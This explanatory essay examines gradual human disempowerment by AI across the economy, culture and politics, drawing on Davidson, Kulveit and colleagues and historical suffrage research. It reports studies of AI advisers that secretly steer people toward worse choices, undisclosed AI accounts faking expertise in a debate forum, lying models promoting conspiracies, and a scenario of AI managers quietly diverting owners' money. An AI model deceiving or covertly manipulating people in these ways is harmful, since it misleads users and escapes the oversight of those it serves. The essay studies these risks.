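American consumer spending already depends heavily on the rich. The top fifth of households by income account for about 60% of it, up from 50% before the dot-com crash, according to an analysis by Mark Zandi of Moody's described in Pringle's *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (2026). The average household in the top fifth therefore spends six times as much as the average household below it, up from four times before the crash. In the year to early 2026, the top fifth's spending grew by 4% after inflation, while everyone else's did not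 grow. The richest tenth alone make nearly half of all purchases, the most since 1989, according to Kousaki's *Η οικονομία του 10%* (2026), an article on a Greek business site.

These estimates may be too high. The government's survey of household spending put the top fifth's share at about 39% in 2023, although such surveys tend to miss a lot of spending by the rich. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reported new data suggesting the gap was closing, but economists warned that people's use of credit might be hiding its true size.

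AI investment is the other main source of American growth. In November 2026 the government raised its estimate of annual growth in the third quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to stronger investment in AI and software, as well as consumer spending. How much AI contributes to growth depends largely on imports. If a company buys $100 of foreign chips for a data center, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract $100 for imports when they calculate GDP, because GDP counts only what is produced in the United States.

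James Knightley of the bank ING credited technology investment with 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter, without subtracting imports. The investment firm Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* gives a higher estimate for a period of three quarters. Federal Reserve economists put AI's contribution at 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% growth, about a third, and said that imported parts had held it down, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips roughly canceled out investment in computers and software in the third quarter. For 2025, estimates of AI's contribution ranged from 92% of growth in the first half to "basically zero" for the whole year, according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last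 year*.

Companies build data centers because they expect to sell computing to businesses and the public, so this investment still ultimately depends on human customers. But it is already changing what the economy produces. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that AI construction is drawing workers and materials away from other projects. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, and housing construction continued to fall. Higher interest rates and the deportation of construction workers probably also contributed to the decline in housing construction.

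### Davidson's reply: somebody owns the machines

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues skip a step in their argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that the income from production has to go to someone. If AI systems earn nothing, all of it goes to the owners of capital, such as data centers, land and shares, and those owners are people. They could have highly capable AI invest their money. The human share of income would then stay at 100%, and markets would go on producing what people with money wanted.

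Davidson also considers what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. Companies can make more copies of an AI much faster than people can raise and train a worker. Companies would have reason to keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than its running costs, and competition would push AI wages down to roughly the cost of computing. Human income from capital would then be far larger than anything AI systems could save. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

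Davidson sees no reason why competition would force owners to give up their property. An owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. He therefore expects economic power to become concentrated in a small group of people, with humanity as a whole remaining in control. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with AI otherwise doing what its developers intended, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

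### Who would receive the income

Current ownership supports Davidson's prediction of concentration. Pringle reports that the top fifth of Americans by income hold almost 90% of company shares and mutual funds. If all income were distributed in proportion to share ownership, the other four-fifths would receive a little over 10% of it. By Zandi's estimate, they now account for about 40% of consumer spending, so the economy would have to grow about fourfold for them to keep spending as much.

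Growth on that scale is possible if AI can do all the work, but it would not help people who own nothing. About 42% of American families held no shares in 2022, even through a retirement account. Many of them own homes, which could become more valuable if land grew scarce, but a family can sell its home to pay for food only once. The gap in ownership is wider between countries. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. Most countries also have no leading AI company to tax.

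Davidson's reply does not remove the danger for most people, because someone without wages or capital has no purchasing power, whether the money has gone to machines or to other people. His reply matters more for possible remedies, because human owners can feel sympathy or shame, and a government can tax them.

### AI systems as owners and buyers

Davidson's argument could fail if AI systems came to own property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some might in effect own themselves. No country recognizes AI systems as legal persons that can own property, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow something close to it. A person could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. Courts have not settled whether this would work,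 and legislatures could easily forbid it. Owners would have little reason to give their property away, although people who had grown fond of an AI system might.

A likelier problem is that AI systems would spend their owners' money badly. Davidson names this as one way Kulveit and colleagues could rescue their argument. Suppose an AI system manages a fortune and each year diverts 2% of it to purposes its owner would not have chosen. After 50 years, the owner has only about 36% of what they would have had without the diversions. The owner might never notice, because the fortune could still have grown every year.

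Shareholders have long faced a similar problem. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that shareholders in large American companies had lost control to the managers. Shareholders have still done well since then, helped by audits, courts and the threat of takeovers. Those safeguards depend on people understanding what managers do, and they might fail if AI systems managed companies and only other AI systems could follow the accounts.

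Davidson describes how owners could lose out without being deceived. People might prefer products that flatter them to ones that warn them, and come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims. Cautious investors would keep their shares but control less and less of the economy. He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected, though still less likely than a concentration of power.

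Concentrated ownership would also make it harder for everyone else to keep political power. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen note in *Wealth and Power* that people in the city republics of ancient Greece and Rome and medieval Italy widely assumed that shared political power would last only while wealth was shared too. In the tenth century, after a run of bad winters, a Byzantine emperor banned poor peasants from selling their land to nobles. He said he was protecting the poor, but he probably also feared that richer nobles would challenge him for power.

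## Human creators and audiences in culture

Culture here includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. It has always needed people, since an idea lasts only if somebody remembers it and passes it on. Even people with little money influence culture, because songs, manners and religious beliefs pass between relatives, friends and strangers who rarely charge for them.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson built a theory of cultural evolution on this dependence in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Ideas vary, people copy some of them more than others, and the most copied ones become more common, somewhat as successful genes do. People have three roles in this process:

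- They make culture, by inventing something or by changing what they have learned.
- They choose what spreads, by copying what seems useful, what most others do or what successful people do.
- They carry culture through their own lives. A belief that kills or impoverishes the people who hold it leaves fewer of them to teach it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a culture's need for living people to carry it has limited how harmful it can become. Communities with ruinous customs tended to lose out to their rivals, and an ideology that destroyed its followers ran out of people to spread it.

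### How slowly harmful ideas die out

Suppose births balance ordinary deaths in a sect of 1,000 people, but its extreme fasts kill another 50 members a year. The sect shrinks if parents teach its beliefs only to their own children, but it grows despite these deaths if its preachers also convert 80 outsiders a year. Boyd and Richerson's theory allows for this because people learn from teachers and other admired figures as well as from their parents.

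Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he described as rejecting all violence and sex. In southern France, only a small elite lived by those rules. Ordinary believers married and had children, and the sect lasted more than 150 years. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against it in 1209, inquisitors hunted down the survivors, and the last known member of the elite in the region was burned at the stake in 1321. The Church also persecuted heretics who had no objection to sex, so the sect's fate is better evidence that a stronger group can stamp out ideas it dislikes than that harmful ideas die out by themselves.

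Competition between groups also works slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate that conflict broke up about 2% to 31% of small societies there per generation. They calculated that, at such rates, a custom that helped its group survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to replace a worse one. Duvenaud thinks this kind of selection has since weakened, because societies are richer and increasingly share one global culture. Someone who watches a belief ruin a neighbor can reject it at once, so people's own choices probably protect them more than competition between groups does.

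### How AI could take over each role

The printing press and the camera changed how culture spread, but people still had to write the books and watch the films. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could replace people in all their cultural roles. It already makes songs, pictures and essays cheaply and adapts them to each user. Even when a person writes, an AI system may suggest the phrasing.

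AI could also take over much of the choosing that audiences do now. Many creators already adapt their work to the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. If AI systems read, summarized and recommended most new works, creators would have reason to make works that those systems handled easily, whether or not people liked them best.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then produce similar behavior in other companies' models. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so its spread still depended largely on human choice.

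People would matter less as carriers of ideas if AI systems exchanged ideas that no person followed. An ideology could then survive among machines even if it ruined every human who believed it. Culture might also change too fast for people to learn which ideas are dangerous, the way they slowly learned to recognize spam.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could similarly flourish while machines produced most of what shaped society.

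### How much AI makes and how much people consume

AI already produces a large share of new work in some fields. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published online between 2020 and May 2025. It estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles by November 2024. But it classed only 14% of the articles in Google's search results as AI-written.

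The gap is wider in music. In November 2025 the French streaming service Deezer said it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, 34% of all new deliveries. These tracks accounted for about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of that to be fraudulent, with bots playing tracks to collect royalties. Genuine listening to these tracks may therefore have been as little as 0.15% of all listening.

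These figures suggest that people were losing their role as makers faster than their role as choosers. The figures are at least a year old, and AI has improved since. Dislike of the music may not explain the low numbers, because 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey for Deezer could not tell AI-made tracks from human ones. Listeners may not have come across most of the AI-made tracks.

Counts of articles and tracks also don't include AI systems that join human conversations. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes an experiment in which 34 undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online debate forum over four months. The accounts guessed users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and used those guesses to tailor replies. Some claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. The forum's users and moderators objected only after the experiment had ended.

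### When AI argues openly

AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift toward the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

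| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for preparation time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

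The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People who read more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

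In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Among participants who took a follow-up survey after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

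Listeners are poor at spotting falsehoods, so much depends on the companies that build the models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, and people rated the models that promoted one as more informative. Telling the models to say only accurate things made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model almost always refused to try.

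AI models from different companies also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### When AI steers covertly

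Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot that tries to argue about politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that one campaign's chatbots texted voters before the 2026 midterm elections and only 1.7% replied. A chatbot that people already use for other things could avoid this problem by slipping political arguments into ordinary conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the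 open conversation moved it by 21.

The comparison makes open argument look somewhat more effective than it is, because that conversation came after the eight weeks and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects fade. A 1-point shift could also decide a close election if it reached every voter. Still, the result makes it less likely that chatbots are secretly transforming people's politics.

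Covert steering has worked much better when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people faced decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some consulted an AI adviser that secretly promoted a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences toward the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the misled participants still called their adviser helpful.

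Experts follow such advice too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to study a policy with an AI agent's help. At several points the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. They chose the agent's favored method 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

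These people had asked for help with a decision they had not yet made, whereas Velez and colleagues' participants already held a view and might rarely have brought up the subject themselves. This probably explains much of the gap between the results. Choosing what to read, what to wear or how to answer a friend is more like asking for advice than arguing about politics, so AI could influence everyday culture more than it influences votes.

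People may also resist AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they doubted that it could change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

### Davidson's reply about audiences

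Davidson expects AI to make most culture but thinks people will still decide what thrives, as long as they have much more money than AI systems do. Works need an audience, and he expects paying audiences to favor culture that is good for them. He thinks people who fall for harmful culture will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. He accepts that an ideology in favor of human extinction could now spread without human carriers, but he expects a rich audience that wants to live to reject it. That audience could be small if a few people own most of the machines.

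Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever makes most of the culture can therefore influence what audiences will pay for. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but can affect what billionaires think. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made culture. Another participant objected that people already make clickbait for profit, and that companies with human shareholders could use AI to make far more of it.

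One reader doubted that the volume of AI-made culture would matter. The French court read Voltaire, even though he mocked it, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. With AI, wit would be plentiful. Even if only 1% of AI-made works supported humanity's interests, they could be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose them.

Both this argument and Davidson's assume that people can tell what is good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of trouble in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe cases, such as the AI confirming a user's delusions, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Milder ones were more common. In about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, either the AI risked distorting users' beliefs or users handed it moral judgments or personal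 decisions.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, ratings were above average for conversations with such risks and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a partner a message the AI had written.

Users therefore seem to penalize harm they notice quickly, which gives Davidson some support, but they may reward an AI that misleads them without their noticing. His argument about status also requires harm to become visible before too many people copy the behavior that causes it. Film stars who smoked looked healthy and successful for decades before they fell ill, and millions of people copied them.

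## Why votes were granted and what they change

Politicians need votes only because the law requires them to win elections, so the power of the vote may depend on whatever led elites to pass that law. If people won the vote by threatening to strike or revolt, and voting works only while they can still make that threat, then its power comes from the threat. But voting has power of its own if it changes what governments do for people who have little else to bargain with.

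### A promise the poor could believe

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. Parliament widened the franchise again in 1867 and 1884. These reforms are puzzling because the wealthy men who passed them could expect poorer voters to tax the rich.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor usually can't organize a revolt, but an event such as a war or a slump occasionally gives them the chance. Like the soldiers in the earlier model, the poor trust the vote more than an offer of money, because it lets them keep setting taxes after the threat of revolt has passed.

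Aidt and Jensen's version adds repression, which the original model leaves out. The invented figures below compare the elite's options over 20 years. A revolution would cost the elite 2,000 coins and destroy so much that the poor would gain only 200. Under democracy, taxes would move 30 coins a year from the elite to the poor.

| Elite's response | Cost to the elite | Gain to the poor | Do the poor revolt? |
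|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 200 | Yes |
| Transfers, if only 1 year is dangerous | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Transfers, if 10 years are dangerous | 300 | 300 | No |
| The vote | 600 | 600 | No |
| Repression | 400 or 900 | 0 | No |

If the danger of revolution is rare, the poor can expect only 30 coins from transfers, compared with 200 from a revolution, so the elite has to choose between repression and granting the vote. It will use force if that costs 400 coins, but grant the vote if force costs 900. If the danger keeps returning, the poor can count on 300 coins in transfers, and the elite can keep the peace without giving up power.

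A well-organized working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because it can enforce transfers without voting. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance decades before it had a government that answered to voters.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people use other leverage to win the vote, and that the vote is worth accepting only if it still works after that leverage is gone. They assume that elites can't take the vote back. But French politicians took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after introducing universal male suffrage.

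### Evidence that elites were afraid

British politicians often said they were acting out of fear. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Farm workers had rioted across southern England in 1830, and crowds rioted in London's Hyde Park the year before the 1867 reform. In Sweden, conservatives accepted wider voting rights in 1918 after revolutions in Russia and Germany and mass protests at home. But Grey was trying to win over a Parliament full of landowners, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger.

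Fear is also hard to measure, and hardship at home could cause both unrest and reform. Aidt and Jensen therefore looked at revolutions in other countries, which could alarm a government regardless of conditions at home. In March 1848 the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe, then promised reform to the crowd outside his palace.

In twelve Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform by 75%. If a country had a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year, one more revolution would raise it to about 7%. The effect was larger in countries closer to the revolution.

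Revolutions can also spread ideas, and a king who granted the vote after one may have been persuaded rather than frightened. Aidt and Jensen tried to account for this by counting each country's prominent liberal writers, but this made little difference to the result. When they also controlled for everything that affected all the countries in a given year, the estimate became somewhat less certain. Fear was probably an important cause of reform, but these data can't fully separate its effect from that of persuasion.

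### Why elites might share power willingly

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that many wealthy voters stood to gain from a larger electorate, even if nobody threatened them. Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters, 40 of whom might switch parties. A politician can offer each of those 40 a favor worth £25 and give the other 60 nothing. A sewer would be worth £5 to every resident but would win fewer votes.

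If the town has 1,000 voters and 400 of them might switch, the same money buys favors worth only £2.50 each, so promising the sewer is now the better way to win an election. The 60 original voters who used to get nothing are £5 better off, so most of the old electorate gains by letting others vote.

British cities badly needed sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for drains, clean water and paved roads.

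Spending on welfare fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the theory that elites granted the vote as a promise of redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War accounts for some of that increase. *Franchise extension and fiscal structure in the United Kingdom 1820-1913* found no compelling evidence that wider voting rights increased redistribution before the war. Lizzeri and Persico don't deny that unrest helped bring about reform, and the two explanations can both be true.

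Some historians think party competition mattered more. In 1866 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal plan to widen the franchise. The next year he passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping the new voters would be grateful. The Conservatives lost the following election. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest. They conclude that Disraeli saw reform as inevitable and was trying to limit the damage to his party.

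### How women won the vote

Party competition explains women's suffrage better than the threat of revolution does, because women were not threatening one. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they could not have overthrown the state. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their theory doesn't apply here and attribute the reform mostly to changing social values.

Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, gives more weight to politicians' self-interest. In about 44% of countries, women gained the vote after some men already had it. Teele argues that reform came in these countries when a party in a close contest expected to win most of the women's votes. Suffrage movements helped by showing politicians what women wanted and building organizations that could bring women to the polls.

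Conservatives in Chile supported women's suffrage because they expected Catholic women to vote for them. Across 32 countries, the leaders in office when women gained the vote were about evenly divided among left, center and right. Parties also tried to choose which women could vote. Norway first gave the vote to women who owned property, and Britain to older and wealthier women. *Militancy shines on the big screen* (Teele, 2015) credits the British reform of 1918 largely to an alliance between the new Labour Party and Liberal suffragists.

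Institutions' need for women can't explain the timing of women's suffrage. Women had always done essential work, and Switzerland depended on that work as much as its neighbors did, yet Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Swiss men had to approve the change in a referendum, so a party that wanted women's votes could not enfranchise them through legislation alone.

If Teele is right, elections can spread political power to people who have little other leverage. Politicians who have to compete for some people's votes may have reason to let more people vote. This incentive depends on real competition, since a ruling party that can't lose doesn't need new supporters.

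### What governments did for new voters

American states gave women the vote at different times, so researchers can see what changed afterwards. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller found that child mortality fell by 8–15% once women could vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Local governments sharply increased spending on public health and sent workers door to door to teach hygiene, such as boiling milk and washing hands.

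Miller's earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), gives several reasons to doubt that greater concern for children led some states both to let women vote sooner and to improve public health sooner. Child deaths did not start falling faster just before the laws changed. The effect of suffrage was similar in states where a constitutional amendment imposed it in 1920. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases such as diphtheria, which better hygiene would be expected to prevent.

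Politicians responded partly to how they feared women might vote. In 1921 Congress funded a national health care program for mothers and babies, and one historian quoted by Miller says politicians were afraid women would vote as a bloc. Women did not do so, and Congress let the program end in 1929. Politicians may therefore do less for a group of voters once they learn how the group votes.

The benefits also reached families who still could not vote. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage got about one more year of schooling, compared with an average of 5.2 years before. Many of these children lived in the South, where registrars kept most Black women from voting.

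The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the literacy tests that those registrars had used. In Mississippi, fewer than 8% of Black adults had registered to vote just before the law, and more than half had by 1967, according to *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, NBER, 2012). The paper studied how state governments then divided money among counties.

They compared counties with large and small Black populations, before and after the law, in southern states that had used literacy tests and in those that had not. Without the comparison between states, they might have credited the law with changes that were happening across the whole South. For each additional percentage point of Black residents, a county's state funding per person grew by 0.57%, or about 16% in a county where 29% of residents were Black, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections*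 (2015). Funding rose roughly in proportion to turnout.

Black voters were not close to a majority in any southern state, so they gained this money as a minority whose support politicians wanted. Wright adds that Black neighborhoods got more paved roads and street lights, and that cities hired more Black police officers and firefighters. The economy's need for Black workers is unlikely to explain these gains, because by the late 1960s machines picked nearly all of the South's cotton, which Black workers had once picked by hand. But Black southerners also had the federal government's support, and local officials would not have let them vote without it.

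Brazil offers an even cleaner test, because the people affected already had the legal right to vote. Until the 1990s voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and officials threw out many ballots because of mistakes. Electronic machines let voters type a number and check the candidate's photograph. In 1998 only towns with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines, which let Fujiwara compare towns just above and just below that size in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015). In the 2010 version, he estimated that the machines in effect gave the vote to 11% of the electorate, mostly people with little education.

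Brazilian states where most voters used electronic voting machines in 1998 were the first to shift their spending toward health care. The others followed after 2002, when everyone used the machines. The machines increased health spending by about a third, according to From Poverty to Power's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017). Pregnant women saw doctors more often and had fewer underweight babies.

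The main change was that officials now counted poor Brazilians' votes. These voters had not become more useful to employers or more likely to revolt. However, Schneider (2020), in *Free or fair elections?*, points out that the voting machines also made it harder to cheat during the count, so some of the effect may come from more honest elections.

These studies are good evidence that votes can change public spending even when the economy needs the voters no more than before. They don't show that votes would have as much effect if the economy needed nobody. In all three cases, the country still relied on most people's work and taxes, and the new voters weren't asking for a large part of its wealth.

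### Retired people

Retirees are the largest group in rich countries who are treated well without doing much paid work. Only about one in five Americans aged 65 or over has a job. Yet about a third of federal spending goes to Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, and Medicare, which mainly pays for older people's health care.

The US federal government spends several times more per person on the old than on children, although state and local spending on schools narrows the gap. Poverty has also fallen more among the old. In 1959, 35% of older Americans and 27% of children were poor by the official measure, and by 2024 the figures were about 10% and 14%. If governments looked after people mainly because they needed their work, they should favor children, who will be workers one day.

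Voting is an obvious explanation, since children can't vote and retirees vote more than anyone else. About 75% of Americans aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Retirees can also punish politicians quickly. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare and charged better-off retirees for the new benefits. The next summer, angry older people surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a congressman who had backed the law. Congress repealed most of the law within months.

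But dictatorships pay pensions too. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found little difference in pension spending between democracies and other countries with similar incomes and populations. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans more politically active by giving them more money, more free time and something to defend. Votes may therefore do more to explain why pensions are hard to cut than why they exist.

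Retirees also have a claim based on past work. Most paid taxes for decades on the promise of a pension. A government that broke this promise would give current workers reason to resent paying, so pensions are partly a delayed payment for labor the economy did need. But the first American pensioners got far more than they had paid in. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security check in 1940, had paid $24.75 in contributions. She lived to 100 and collected almost $23,000.

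Younger people have their own reasons to support pensions. Many would otherwise have to support their parents, and nearly all expect to grow old themselves. They also tend to think older people deserve help. In a survey of 23 European countries, published in 2006, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people were more concerned about the old than about the sick and disabled, the unemployed or immigrants. People rarely blame someone for getting old, but they often suspect the unemployed could find work if they tried.

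No single explanation fits all of this. Children's family ties and moral claims are as strong as retirees', so votes and past contributions probably explain part of the difference between the two groups. The unemployed can vote, but there are fewer of them, they vote less, and most workers don't expect to be unemployed for long.

The treatment of retirees is evidence against the idea that people are treated well only while someone needs their labor, but it is much weaker evidence about how people who have never worked would be treated. They would have no past contributions to cite, and there might be few workers left to tax. If most people were in that position, they would have a large majority of the votes, but they would be asking for money from the owners of machines, who might not expect to ever need the same help.

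### Votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans in many towns and counties voted on whether to restrict the building of data centers, which house the computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

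The companies had far more money than their opponents. Residents could not have stopped them by refusing to work, because a finished data center employs few people. The residents' power came from laws that let them decide the question directly. This may also explain why the residents did better than the surveys of national policy described earlier would suggest. A voter who dislikes a congressman's position on data centers may still support him for other reasons, but a ballot measure covers only one issue.

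Data centers are probably less unpopular across the country than the results suggest, since opponents are most likely to force a vote where many people already agree with them. The results are also weak evidence of how many data centers companies will build. A company that loses in one town can apply to another, where residents may want the tax revenue more. It can try to change voters' minds, perhaps with the kind of AI persuasion described earlier. It can also ask a state legislature to take the decision away from towns, and most of the towns that voted would have no legal power to prevent that.

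## Whether laws and constitutions hold when the power behind them fades

When a state legislature takes a decision away from a town, the town's residents can still vote, but their votes decide less. The same could happen to voters across a whole country. A constitution gives citizens de jure power, such as the vote, but they may need de facto power, such as the ability to strike or withhold taxes, to make anyone respect it. Whether their rights would outlast their de facto power depends on why powerful people obey laws that nobody above them can enforce.

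### How elites buy back lost power

After the Civil War, slavery ended in the American South and Black men gained the vote. Yet the region still had large plantations, low wages and little schooling. Its income per person was about 70% of the national level before the war and only about half in the 1940s. In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that planters made up for their loss of formal power by using more de facto power, including bribery, control of political parties and violence.

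Suppose landowners spend 40 coins a year on bribes and armed gangs, which lets them hold wages down in eight years out of ten. They stop at 40 because another coin would bring in less than a coin of extra profit. Their workers then win the right to vote, which cancels out the effect of 30 coins. Spending 70 coins now has the same effect that spending 40 had before, so the landowners spend 70 and hold wages down as often as they did before. The workers don't match this spending because there are so many of them that each would rather leave the expense to others.

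The offset is exact only under special assumptions, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge, but it shows how formal rules can change while outcomes do not. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), they add that making the vote somewhat stronger can backfire because it gives the elite more reason to fight democracy. If the vote is strong enough, the elite gives up and democracy becomes permanent. They also describe an intermediate case, "captured democracy", in which elections survive but economic policy suits the elite. Citizens may still prefer captured democracy to dictatorship because it provides public services they value.

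Acemoglu and Robinson think reform works better when it also reduces what elites can gain from control or makes control harder. England's revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament, and alongside this many trading monopolies ended. In the American South, the old order lasted until machines took over cotton picking, Black workers moved north, and the civil rights movement and the federal government intervened.

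### When citizens keep their rights but lose their leverage

The same equations can describe citizens who keep the vote but lose de facto power. Suppose automation makes strikes useless, saving the landowners the 50 coins they had been spending to overcome them. The landowners now spend 20 coins instead of 70 and still get their way in eight years out of ten, so citizens are no worse off at first. Policy becomes worse for citizens only if they keep losing power after the landowners' spending has fallen to zero.

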